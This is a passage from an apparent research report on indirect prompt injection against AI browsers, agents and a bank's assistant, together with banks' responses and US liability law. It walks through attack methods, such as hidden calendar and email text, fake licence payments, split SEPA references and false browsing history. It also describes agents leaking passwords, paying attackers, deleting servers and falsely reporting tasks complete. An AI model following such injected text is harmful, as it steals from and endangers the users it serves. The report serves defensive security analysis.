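Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, demonstrated a larger version at the Black Hat conference on 5 August 2026. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* (2026) describes the attack on Claude in Chrome, which began when the user asked for a summary of recent emails, one of which contained invisible instructions. These led Claude to load what looked like a harmless software package, which ran the attacker's code on pages where the user was logged in. The code copied the user's Gmail messages and could share every file in their Google Drive with the attacker. To take over Slack and X accounts, the attacker requested a login or password reset, and Claude watched Gmail for the emailed code and passed it on.

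Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* reports that the attack also took over the victim's Claude account, and that it worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting. The Washington researchers had already warned that the extension could run code on any page, but they had used this ability only with the user's confirmation and had no working injection. Zenity demonstrated a working injection, but the demonstration doesn't show how often such an email would succeed against an ordinary user.

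### Taking over a password manager through Comet

A password manager is at least as valuable to an attacker, because it stores the passwords themselves, often with recovery codes and private notes. In September 2025, Perplexity announced a partnership that brought 1Password's extension to its Comet browser. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* explains how an attacker could use a calendar invitation to exploit this integration.

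1Password normally requires both the account password and a Secret Key to log in on a new device. The user's device generates the Secret Key, and 1Password cannot recover it. This strongly protects the account against an outsider with a stolen password. However, in Zenity's tests, the 1Password browser extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and automatically logged the browser in to the 1Password website. An agent in that browser was therefore already logged in to the account.

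The invitation displayed normal meeting details, with hostile text much further down. Zenity's researchers made this text resemble the buttons and internal notices that Comet uses while it works, so that following it seemed to be part of accepting the meeting. When the user asked Comet to handle the invitation, the agent opened the 1Password website, found a saved login and revealed the password. It then sent the username and password to the attacker's server by opening a web address that contained them. Comet did this in a side panel, then reported the task complete.

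The attack works only if the user asks Comet to deal with the invitation and the 1Password extension is unlocked, although Zenity calls it a zero-click attack. Neither condition is unusual for someone who uses the two products together.

In a second version, the agent changed the 1Password account's password to one the attacker had chosen. The extension filled in the current password automatically, and after the change 1Password offered a recovery document containing the Secret Key. The agent sent the key and the account's email address to the attacker, who could then use them with the new password to lock the user out.

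Two-factor authentication would have stopped the attacker from logging in with these details. For company accounts, single sign-on (one employer-controlled login for many services) would have blocked the password change unless an administrator approved it. Neither would have stopped the first version, in which the agent copied individual passwords from an account that was already open.

Zenity reported the attacks to both companies on 3 November 2025. Three weeks later, 1Password concluded that its own product had no vulnerability and attributed the risk to AI browsers. Its encryption and login system had worked as designed, but that design included automatic login. In January 2026, 1Password added an option to turn off automatic login to its website and another that requires approval before the extension fills in a password. The approval request appears in a pop-up that the agent cannot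 see, so text in the agent's context cannot replace the user's consent. Such text did replace consent in CrAIBench when confirmation was left to the model.

Perplexity improved its detection of hostile text, made Comet ask for confirmation more often and let users block the agent from chosen sites. Zenity considers the site block the strongest of these measures because it applies regardless of the model's output. But when Zenity (2026) made the attack public in March, 1Password's new options and Perplexity's site block were all off by default. People who have just installed Comet probably don't know about the danger, so they are unlikely to turn these protections on.

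### False browsing history

Some AI browsers let the agent consult the user's browsing history, which can help it find a page the user visited last week. An attacker can put false entries in that history. In the attack that Zenity calls HistoryFixing, the user or the agent clicks once on a hostile link, and the page that opens uses a 16-year-old browser feature to record visits that never happened. According to SC Media (2026), the page runs quickly through different addresses and could make it appear that the user had visited pornographic sites or researched embarrassing medical conditions.

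The attack is a form of memory injection in which the browser, rather than the agent's own software, stores the false history. Deleting the assistant's saved memories would therefore not remove it. Zenity says it stays until the user clears the history manually. It is also reasonable for the agent to rely on browsing history, since it is normally good evidence of what someone has done.

Zenity reports that false history led Gemini to delete running servers in the user's Amazon Web Services account and Edge to leak the user's private browsing history. In Atlas, it led the agent to give the attacker access to a private GitHub repository. The user can revoke that access but cannot take back code the attacker has already copied, and deleted servers may be lost for good without a backup. These demonstrations show that an agent can act on false history once it reads it. The attacker still needs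 the user to make a later request that leads the agent to read that history, and in tests of other kinds of memory, this step often failed.

### Which products did better

Chrome with Gemini did best in Zenity's tests, according to SC Media. The researchers had trouble getting it to open a hostile address, and Google was the only one of the five companies to fix every flaw they reported. Google also paid them $1,000. The other companies said they could not reproduce some of the flaws, did not consider them worth fixing or already knew about them. SC Media also reports that the researchers could not make Gemini interfere with local files. But Zenity says Gemini gave an attacker control of a user's computer through a Jupyter notebook, a programming tool on that computer.

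The Washington researchers Roesner and Kohlbrenner rank the products differently. They place Chrome with Gemini among the riskier ones, along with Atlas and Comet, and warn particularly about Claude for Chrome. They consider Brave, Edge and Firefox safer because their agents can do less. Firefox, for example, gave its model only the text of a page that the user chose to summarise, so its agent couldn't pay a bill. The two assessments of Gemini are compatible, since an agent may resist most attacks and still cause great damage when one succeeds.

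Edge's good rating may already be out of date. Zenity got Edge's agent to leak browsing history and corrupt a database. The attacks may have succeeded because Microsoft had added abilities since February, or because Zenity and the Washington researchers tested different modes. Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the Washington study, but the researchers published their test pages, so others can check the result.

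Fixes that blocked a specific action often left another way to achieve the same result. After Perplexity blocked Comet from opening files on the user's computer, Zenity got around the block twice by writing the file's address differently. OpenAI prevented Atlas from clicking the final purchase button on Amazon, but in Zenity's demonstration the agent put goods in the basket, changed the delivery address to the attacker's and then asked Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to place the order.

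SecurityWeek reported in August 2026 that the Atlas and Claude attacks remained unpatched. OpenAI had acknowledged the Atlas findings in January, and Anthropic had classified the Claude reports as "informative", a label companies commonly use for reports that do not require a fix. SecurityWeek argues that Atlas had no easy patch because the attack used the abilities that make an AI browser useful. An AI browser does need to read pages and act on them, but it can still require approval outside the agent's control before the agent changes a delivery address or shares an entire Drive.

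Atlas closed before this dispute was resolved. SC Media gives its lifespan as 20 months, but OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) is dated 21 October 2025, less than ten months before the shutdown. Closing Atlas did not remove the kind of access that made Zenity's attacks on it possible. According to Android Authority (2026), OpenAI's desktop app now has a browser with a password manager and autofill. It would take a new test to find out whether that browser keeps stored passwords away from the agent.

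### Demonstrations and actual victims

All of these attacks were demonstrations by researchers. The Washington group used its own accounts and test pages, and PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* notes that Zenity's research did not confirm widespread exploitation. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary that describes the flaws as "causing significant harm to users' privacy and property", although the event it describes is a conference talk. Counting such entries as thefts would overstate how many people have lost money or data.

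The lack of confirmed victims is only somewhat reassuring, because victims would have little to notice. In the 1Password demonstration, the user saw an accepted meeting, while the password left the computer in an ordinary page request. A real victim might discover the theft only when a stranger logged in to one of their accounts, and would probably blame a phishing email or a data breach at the company that runs the account.

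## Payment attacks found on live websites and in a bank's assistant

Zenity and the Washington researchers attacked AI browsers with pages, emails and invitations they had written themselves. Other teams have searched the public web for instructions that strangers had left for AI agents. They found some instructions to send money, but no confirmed case of a victim's agent doing so. A security firm also found a way to attack a bank's own assistant through the reference text on an incoming transfer, which a web search would not reveal.

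### Searches of the public web

In April 2026, Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots of 2–3 billion web pages. Software picked out pages with phrases typical of prompt injection, Gemini checked whether the text was out of place, and people reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, and many were research papers or articles about prompt injection.

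The real instructions were mainly pranks, advice on how to summarise the page, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a few attempts to steal data and some to delete the user's files. It judged these attempts unsophisticated and thought they came mostly from individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks.

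The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so this could mean a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases and checked the 27,860 matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. The affected pages came from only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate sites) in the sample. The researchers also worked out who had added the text.

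| Who added the text | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Outside contributors, for example in job advertisements | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, for example in comments | 220 | 127 | 81 |

Website users wrote under 2% of the injections, but these appeared on 81 of the 285 hosts. A stranger's comment is a particular problem because it can appear on a site the agent's user has good reason to trust. Page counts can exaggerate how many people are involved. For example, one common instruction, to send the user to a specific website, appeared 1,262 times on a single host. The most widespread instruction only asked for random numbers.

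Khodayari and colleagues tested whether such text works in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. The highest rate at which models followed the injected instructions was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%, perhaps because the models could tell that the text came from a comment or a hidden element. The injected text was mostly crude and the models only summarised pages, so these results are weak evidence of how models would respond to a carefully written request for payment, or how an agent that can pay would behave.

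### The $5,000 PayPal instruction

Forcepoint, which also published the constructed travel-assistant demonstration, released ten examples of indirect prompt injection from live websites in the same week as Google's report. The company found them by searching for phrases such as "If you are an LLM" (Sewani, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*). Because the ten are a selection, they don't show how common such pages are.

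Two of the attacks found on live websites concern payments. One page had an HTML comment, which browsers do not display, containing a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and instructions for completing the transfer. Another page had metadata that directed agents to a donation link at the payment company Stripe.

Sewani argues that the PayPal text is too specific to be a probe and must be intended for immediate use. The text does suggest that whoever wrote it wanted a payment, or at least wanted to see whether an agent would make one. But for the attack to work, the agent would need to receive HTML comments, which do not appear in screenshots, have access to a PayPal account, and send $5,000 without anyone stopping it. Sewani's conclusion describes every case as ending in a real-world action, but the article reports no victims. Some of the other examples are hard to see as crimes, such as a request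 for a poem about corn and an instruction to repeat the word "cows" in summaries.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) compares the two companies' reports and notes that neither found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, Forcepoint saw the same wording on several domains and suspected that organised tools were behind it. Copying is a simpler explanation for at least some of the repeated wording, since Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they collected.

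The companies' findings also overlap, so adding up their cases would count some of them twice. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had already described the $5,000 page and a second site with the same text. It also described a page designed to make agents buy a $45 pair of running shoes by presenting the purchase as an urgent test. Zscaler later included the shoe site in its list of sites linked to a single attacker.

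### A three-dollar licence fee

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from around July 2026, describes two campaigns. The first targeted agents that help programmers:

1. The attacker published a documentation site for a supposed Python library and filled it with keywords, so that an agent searching for the library would find it.
2. Hidden text and metadata on the site claimed that the agent could fix an error only by buying a $3 developer licence.
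3. The site offered a Stripe payment link and code for sending about 0.0012 ETH to the attacker's wallet.
4. After a cryptocurrency payment, the site displayed a fake licence key.

Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar site. According to SC Media, these sites also tried to get agents to make small payments, for instance to settle a copyright dispute or download a market analysis. A spending limit does little to stop a $3 payment, but requiring the user to approve every new payee would still catch it.

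Zscaler did not confirm that anyone paid the fee. The wallet had received only larger payments, which Zscaler suggests may have come from earlier attacks. Someone could still have paid by card through Stripe, whose records are not public. The site also showed its offer to human visitors, so even a payment of exactly $3 could have come from a person rather than an agent. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* claims that the campaigns resulted in "financial losses", but it is an AI-generated summary, and Zscaler's report does not support that claim.

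Zscaler also tested the site on its own agent, with no real money at risk. The agent could browse and pay, had no spending limit, and was instructed to decide which tools to use. With four of the 26 models tested (15%), the agent paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The result shows that the attacker's text could cause a payment if nothing outside the model blocked it. The 15% is a share of models rather than visits, and many products ask the user before paying, so it does not estimate how many agents visiting the site would pay.

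The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the fake site described it as the official one. No model accepted this claim when Zscaler also supplied the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page supplied. A reliable second source helped here, as the staff directory did in Kwon's tests of false memories.

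Zscaler warns that a mistake like this could contaminate what the agent retrieves later, but it did not test this. The danger is plausible because consolidated memory keeps short facts such as the address of a company's official website. An agent that had stored the fake address might go straight to the fake site weeks later, when asked to open the user's DeBank account.

### A bank's own assistant

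Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a flaw in the assistant of an unnamed bank where the firm has a business account. Customers could ask the assistant to find transactions or add a beneficiary, a saved payee for future transfers.

The underlying mistake was in how the chat window displayed answers. In HTML, the language of web pages, angle brackets mark elements such as images, and some elements can start a program. A chat window should therefore display any brackets in an answer as ordinary characters, but this one often did not. When a researcher asked the assistant to add a beneficiary whose name was the code for an image, the browser tried to display an image. The bank's system blocked a well-known way of attaching a program to the image, but a less common way worked. The researcher achieved this within two minutes of first using the assistant.

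This is cross-site scripting (XSS), an old web flaw that lets an attacker's program run inside someone else's page. The same-origin policy does not stop the program, because the browser treats it as part of the bank's page. In the test, the program used the customer's session to request their email address from the bank, then sent it to an outside server. It could have made other requests in the same way. According to Positive Security, multi-factor authentication, which requires a further proof of identity, was the only remaining barrier to actions such as emptying the account.

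The browser flaw made the prompt injection far more dangerous. An injection alone could influence only what the assistant said and the actions the bank allowed it to take. With the flaw, the attacker only had to get the assistant to repeat some text. The browser then ran that text as a program, and the model could not block what the program did.

So far, the researchers had attacked only themselves, by typing the code into their own chat. To show that an outsider could carry out the attack, they hid the code in an invoice as white text on a white background. If a customer uploaded the invoice and asked the assistant to add the beneficiary, the assistant's answer contained the code, which then ran. The researchers worded the hidden text as a polite request for the full name so that someone could verify it, because a blunt order to the AI was more likely to set off the bank's safeguards.

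The researchers' second route was a bank transfer. SEPA, the euro payment system used across much of Europe, lets the payer add a reference of up to 140 characters but doesn't allow angle brackets. On a conventional banking page, that rule would very probably have prevented the attack. But a language model can decode text, so they replaced the forbidden characters with abbreviations and included a request to convert them back. They split the code across two one-cent transfers. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read both references, joined the halves and displayed the result.

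Positive Security says that a request to list the month's transactions can trigger this attack, but its video doesn't fully demonstrate this. The researchers were wary of sending many suspicious payments through a live banking system, so the customer's request in the video repeated some of the instructions. The video therefore shows that the assistant could assemble working code from transfer references, but not that it would have done so in response to an ordinary question.

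Positive Security reported the flaw on 13 July 2026 and wrote again two days later because it had received no response. The bank acknowledged the second message within ten minutes and announced a fix about two and a half hours after that. In a quick retest, the chat window seemed to always display the code as harmless text. The bank had at first classified the problem as one that customers could use only against themselves, but other people could also put text in front of the assistant.

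### Writing to someone else's transaction history

Anyone who knows a customer's account number can add a line to that customer's transaction history by sending a cent. Many businesses print their account number on invoices. The customer does not have to open a message or visit a website, and normally cannot delete the entry.

An assistant also has good reason to trust the transaction history. The bank supplies the date and the amount, but the sender writes the reference, and the model may receive all three together as text. The history is much like agent memory because it keeps a stranger's words until a later task brings them into the context, even though no agent chose to save them.

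The bank's fix changed how the chat window displays answers, but that alone does not keep transfer references out of the assistant's context. A sender could still try an injection in ordinary words, or state something false. A 140-character reference can hold a supplier's name, a claim that its bank details have changed and a new account number. If the customer later asked the assistant to pay the electricity bill, a search for earlier payments might return that reference.

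Positive Security did not test a false payee of this kind. A careful assistant might detect the fraud because the message came with an incoming payment of one cent, an unusual way for an electricity company to send a notice. The transfer also comes from a bank account, so the attacker would be easier to trace than someone who leaves a comment on a website, although criminals sometimes use other people's accounts.

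### From hostile pages to stolen money

A hidden payment instruction causes a theft only if an agent reads it, follows it and has a way to pay, and neither the user nor the payment company stops the transfer. The web searches measured how many hostile pages exist. Zscaler tested whether models would pay, using an agent it had set up to allow payments. There appear to be no published figures for how often people's agents visit such pages, so nobody can estimate the number of thefts from the number of pages.

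The searches also miss some of the attacks most relevant to payments. They look for known phrases, so they don't detect a false account number presented as a plain fact. Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, such as email, calendars, bank statements and most social media. Those private sources contained the hostile text in several of the most damaging demonstrations.

CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* describes a theft from May 2026. Someone posted a message in Morse code on X, and the chatbot Grok reportedly translated it into plain English in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot, an automated trading bot. Bankrbot then transferred tokens from a wallet associated with Grok. Press reports collected by the AI Incident Database put the tokens' value at between $150,000 and $200,000. The accounts describe a prompt injection that involved no false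 memory. CryptoSlate could not examine the original message because it had been deleted.

A user whose agent paid $3 for a fake licence would have much less to investigate. The card statement would show a small payment through a well-known company, and the agent might explain that it had bought a licence to fix an error. If the user disputed the charge, the payment record would identify the seller but not the text that led the agent to buy. That text could have come from a page the agent had read weeks earlier.

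## US banks' limits on customers' agents and the dispute over losses

In October 2026, several large US banks announced that they would not let outside AI agents act in customers' accounts. Some also changed their terms to make customers responsible for what their agents do. Those terms may not settle who pays for a loss, because federal law limits what consumers owe for unauthorised electronic transfers. But Congress passed that law in 1978, and no court appears to have applied it to a payment by an AI agent.

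### What the banks observed

The immediate trigger seems to have been Meta's launch of a personal AI assistant called Muse a few weeks earlier, according to a legal update in National Law Review (2026). In late October, the news site Axios reported that banks had detected agents inside customers' accounts. Madison Mills, who covers AI for Axios, said in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that in many cases customers had given an agent their username and password, and that most of these agents were following the customer's instructions.

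Mills also described evidence of agents acting without customers' authorisation, such as one that called a bank to make a complaint without first asking the account holder. Gulf News, relaying Axios and Reuters, found no confirmed reports of customers losing money. None of this coverage attributes an agent's behaviour to prompt injection or corrupted memory, but a bank could easily miss either cause because it sees only the agent's requests.

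Axios named Morgan Stanley among the banks dealing with the problem. A spokesperson said the bank had not seen any rogue agents, but the bank began blocking outside agents anyway. According to National Law Review, Charles Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that 10 to 20 times a week his company blocked agents trying to move clients' money. PYMNTS puts the figure at dozens of times a week for Muse alone. Both figures are small for a company with millions of clients, and they exclude any agents that Schwab did not recognise.

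It is unclear how many agents banks fail to recognise. National Law Review describes an agent with the customer's password as indistinguishable from the customer, with the same permissions and no separate record of its actions. But a banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by such agents. Both statements could be partly true if banks can detect some agents from other signs, such as click speed, but miss others.

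### Blocking agents and shifting the risk

JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced his bank's position on 13 October, calling outside agents "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". Three days later, Citigroup said that outside agents could not log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms. The table shows the positions that banks had taken, or that news outlets had attributed to them, by late November.

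| Bank | Agents acting under the customer's login | Read-only access | Responsibility for losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Not allowed | Through open banking providers | Customer's, under terms effective 1 January 2027 |
| Citigroup | Not allowed | Limited, through certain providers | Customer's, under updated terms |
| Bank of America | Cannot move money | Through authorised services | Customer's, under updated terms |
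| Charles Schwab | Blocked | Controlled connections in development | No change reported |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocked | Not reported | No change reported |
| Wells Fargo | Allowed, but the bank may restrict them | Through open banking providers | Customer's, under terms effective 24 November 2026 |
| PNC | Not reported | Not reported | Customer's, under updated terms |

Some banks have both blocked agents and shifted the risk to customers. Citigroup forbids agents to log in, and has told customers that they are responsible for what an agent does if they give it access anyway. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports similar changes at JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens, and interprets Citigroup's terms as leaving the customer at fault even if someone hacks the agent.

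By contrast, under Section 15 of Wells Fargo's new agreement, as National Law Review describes it, customers use agents at their own risk, every transaction an agent starts counts as authorised by the customer, and the bank has no duty to monitor agents. The bank's own summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), is milder. It says requests made through an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you", and that the bank can block certain tools.

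Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for delegates, people whom a customer formally appoints to use the account. The version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) in force from May treats every transaction by a delegate as authorised by the customer, including those the customer "did not want or intend". But the bank gives each delegate a separate login and can limit a delegate to viewing the account. Neither measure applies to an agent using the customer's own password.

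The investment app Robinhood offers accounts made for agents. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, these accounts keep the agent's funds separate, set limits and include a switch that turns the agent off. Robinhood also puts the risk on the customer, but because the funds are separate, a false memory in the agent can cost the customer at most the money in that account.

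### Security and deposits

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, argued in a November blog post that agents should not yet have access to financial accounts. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* quotes the institute's reasoning that a successful prompt injection could let a fraudster empty an account, and that models' resistance to such attacks is "not nearly good enough". Even an agent that rarely fails could cost a customer their savings. Measured resistance varies widely with the model and the test.

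David Sacks, a technology investor whom CBS News identifies as the White House's AI czar, objected to treating customers' agents as intruders. He wrote that most of the activity Axios described involved customers sharing their passwords with agents, and that this may break a bank's rules but is "in no way" a cyberattack. In the same post, reported in The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), he urged banks to support agents directed by users. His example was American Express, which lets customers grant, limit and revoke Muse's access.

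Sacks is right that a customer who uses an agent is not a hacker, but his distinction depends on who sent the agent, and corrupted memory affects agents sent by legitimate users. In the ElizaOS experiment, an authorised agent responding to a genuine request paid the attacker. Sacks does not really dispute the danger of payments, since he calls read-only access a sensible interim step and says that full access with the customer's credentials carries a different kind of risk. He and the Bank Policy Institute therefore disagree less about what agents should do now than about how soon banks should let them do more.

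Banks may also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, has warned that agents could automatically move money from current accounts paying about 0.1% interest to alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. National Law Review cites an estimate that such transfers could cost banks $47 billion a year.

Many customers leave money in low-interest accounts because moving it takes effort. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* calls the resulting profit an "inertia dividend" and warns that even partial use of agents could reduce it. In Pizzolato's *Do AI agents create disintermediation risk for banks?*, Daniela Hawkins, a partner at the consultancy Capco, says that a customer too busy to think about her savings account poses little risk to a regional bank, but a million such customers with agents could pose a material one.

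Some of the banks are building their own alternatives. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan is developing a service called Smart Cash that moves customers' idle money, while Schwab is introducing an assistant called Charley. Banks may also be able to charge for the read-only access they prefer, though regulators have not yet decided whether federal open-banking rules allow this. JPMorgan's renewed data-sharing agreement with the data network Akoya (2025) included new pricing.

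A bank can have both motives, so none of this shows that the security concerns are a pretext. A better test will be what banks allow once they have controlled connections for agents. If an agent can move money only to another account verified as the customer's own, a thief has little opportunity to steal it, but the bank could still lose deposits. Blocking those transfers while allowing riskier payments to strangers would be hard to justify on security grounds.

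### How read-only access works

Under open banking, the customer logs in on the bank's own page and chooses which accounts to share. The bank then gives an outside provider, such as Plaid, a token that works only for the permitted data. The agent gets balances and transactions from the provider without receiving the customer's password, and the customer can cancel the token without changing the password. At JPMorgan, the agent cannot move money or pay bills this way.

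AI companies have begun to set similar limits. TechRadar reports that Google's Gemini has a read-only feature for analysing spending through Google Wallet, and that Anthropic launched a comparable tool in November.

The token doesn't permit payments, so an agent with a false memory cannot use it to make one. But a read-only agent can disclose what it has read, and a transaction history reveals a great deal about someone's health, religion and daily movements. The history also contains text from strangers, such as the transfer references Positive Security used in its attack.

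An agent with read-only access can't send money, but it could still give the user bad advice. If it has stored a false account number for the electricity company, it might tell the user to pay into that account. If the user then makes the transfer themselves, the bank has good grounds to treat it as authorised, which could leave the user with less legal protection than if someone had stolen their password.

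The legal basis for read-only access is also unsettled. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule requiring banks to share data with third parties that customers authorise. Banking groups sued, and a federal court in Kentucky blocked enforcement. The CFPB sent a revised proposal to the White House for review in August 2026. One question under review is who can count as a customer's authorised representative, and the answer could determine whether an AI agent qualifies.

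### Regulation E

Regulation E is the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. It implements the 1978 Electronic Fund Transfer Act and covers debit card payments, online bill payments and most transfers through apps such as Zelle. It does not cover business accounts or ordinary bank wires, and credit cards have separate protections.

A transfer is unauthorised under Regulation E if it meets three conditions:

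- Someone other than the consumer initiated it.
- That person had no actual authority to do so.
- The consumer received no benefit from it.

An exception applies to people the consumer has given an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of access to the account. Wells Fargo's agreement uses nearly the same definition and explicitly includes a username and password. If a consumer gives someone a password, that person's transfers are not unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The CFPB's official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority they were given. The consumer is fully liable for those transfers.

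A consumer's share of the loss from an unauthorised transfer depends on how quickly they report it. Someone who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of learning about the theft owes at most $50. After that, the limit is generally $500. If a consumer does not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, they can lose everything taken after the 60 days, provided the bank proves that an earlier report would have prevented the loss. Carelessness, such as writing a PIN on the card, does not raise these limits.

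### Applying the rule to agents

If a thief steals a bank password, perhaps with a calendar invitation like Zenity's, and uses it to transfer money, the transfer is very probably unauthorised, because the customer never gave the thief access. The official commentary also treats a transfer as unauthorised when someone obtained the access device from the consumer by fraud. A bank could point out that the customer broke its rules by giving the password to an agent, but that would only show carelessness, which does not increase the customer's liability.

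If the agent instead misreads the customer's request, the bank is likely to win. Suppose the customer asks it to pay an electricity bill of $84.20 and it pays $842.00. The customer supplied the login and wanted a payment to this company, so the agent resembles the co-worker who exceeds their authority. Arguing that software is not a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation, probably wouldn't help the customer. If the agent is only a tool, the bank can say that the customer used it to initiate the transfer. If the legal person is the company that runs the agent, the bank can say that the customer gave that company the password. The customer would also have a credit with the electricity company, which is arguably a benefit. If the bank won, the customer would have to seek the money from the electricity company or the agent's developer.

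Corrupted memory is the hardest case. Suppose an attacker plants a false account number in the agent's memory, and the agent sends the customer's electricity payment to that account. The bank can compare the agent to an assistant deceived by a fraudster, and argue that the customer bears the loss because the customer gave the assistant the password, however innocent the mistake was.

The customer can argue that the attacker initiated the transfer and used the agent to carry it out. The customer never gave the attacker a password or any authority, and gained nothing from the payment. On this view, the agent resembles a computer under a hacker's remote control. The comparison is strongest when hostile text makes the agent start a payment the customer never requested. It is weaker when the customer requested a payment and the false memory changed only the recipient, because the customer did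 authorise the agent to send that amount.

An AI browser can act in a session the user has already opened, so the user may never have given it a password. A bank could argue that an open session is also a "means of access", but this is less obvious than it is for a password the customer typed into an agent's settings.

These comparisons suggest how a court might reason, but they don't predict the outcome, and the evidence they depend on may be hard to get. In a lawsuit, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorised. Its records would show a valid login and the recipient's account number, but not the false memory, which the user may have deleted to prevent another theft.

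In March, before the October restrictions, the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute asked the US standards agency NIST for voluntary guidance on agentic AI, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026). Their letter, quoted in FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute and ABA Recommend AI Agent Security Guides*, says such guides would help a bank determine which system is acting, what it is authorised to do and what records exist if something goes wrong. Signed proof of a customer's authorisation could supply some of this information.

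### Can a bank's terms decide who pays?

Under JPMorgan's terms for January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything the agent does, and the bank will treat the agent's instructions as the customer's own. On their own, these terms would make the customer bear the loss when an agent acts on a false memory, but the Electronic Fund Transfer Act makes any agreement unenforceable to the extent that it waives a consumer's rights under the Act. Michelle (2026), in *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes*, notes that banks' warnings about liability do not automatically override federal law.

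Authority comes from the customer, who can grant an agent very broad authority, so a bank can argue that its terms simply record this grant. A customer can argue that nobody gives an agent authority to pay a thief, and that a clause treating such a payment as authorised is in effect a waiver. The argument matters most for corrupted memory, because the terms are less likely to decide who bears the loss in other cases. Regulation E probably leaves the loss with the customer when an agent misreads its user, even without the new terms, and the terms probably cannot remove the customer's protection when a thief uses a stolen password.

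National Law Review suggests that a bank that offers agents an approved connection can argue more strongly that a customer acted unreasonably by sharing a password instead. That may help the bank in disputes over business accounts. In a consumer's claim under Regulation E, where carelessness does not matter, the bank would first have to explain why unreasonable behaviour does.

The update also advises banks to display such terms prominently, in plain language, where a customer is likely to connect an agent. It recommends that banks be able to respond when a customer withdraws an agent's access, for instance by replacing the customer's login details. Under Regulation E, a customer who tells the bank that an agent no longer has permission is protected against the agent's later transfers. But a customer who doesn't know that the agent has a false memory has no reason to tell the bank until the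 money has gone.

Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial-services lawyers expect litigation, but court decisions may be slow. JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) and Wells Fargo's agreement both require arbitration for most disputes, so a private arbitrator decides them instead of a court. Wells Fargo's customers also give up the right to bring class actions. Even if an arbitrator ruled that a bank must refund a payment caused by a false memory, the ruling would not bind the next arbitrator.

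Regulators have not settled the question either. In June, Representative Bill Foster raised the lack of legal certainty about agents' payments, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). When a senator later asked Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for assistant Treasury secretary, who should be responsible for a rogue agent's transfer, she said many questions were still unanswered.

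The agent's developer might also have to pay for losses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI companies should be liable for what they build, and PYMNTS reports that Bank of America is working out liability rules with agent developers. Regulation E can already apply to a company that does not hold the customer's account, if the company issues its own means of transferring money from the account and has no agreement with the bank. An assistant that only enters the customer's existing password may fall outside that provision.

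### The UK and the EU

UK and EU law already lets outside companies licensed as payment initiation services start payments with the customer's consent, and banks generally have to give them access. If such a payment was unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer, then recovers the money from the service if the service was responsible. An AI company could get a licence or work with a company that has one.

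A customer in the UK or EU who gives an agent their password might be worse off than one in the US. Customers usually bear at most £35 of an unauthorised payment in the UK, or €50 in the EU, but they can lose this protection if they were grossly negligent with their login details. UK banks must also reimburse most fraud victims who were tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. That rule applies when a fraudster deceives the consumer, so it is unclear whether it covers payments where the fraudster deceived only the consumer's agent.

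## Signed payment authorisations for AI agents

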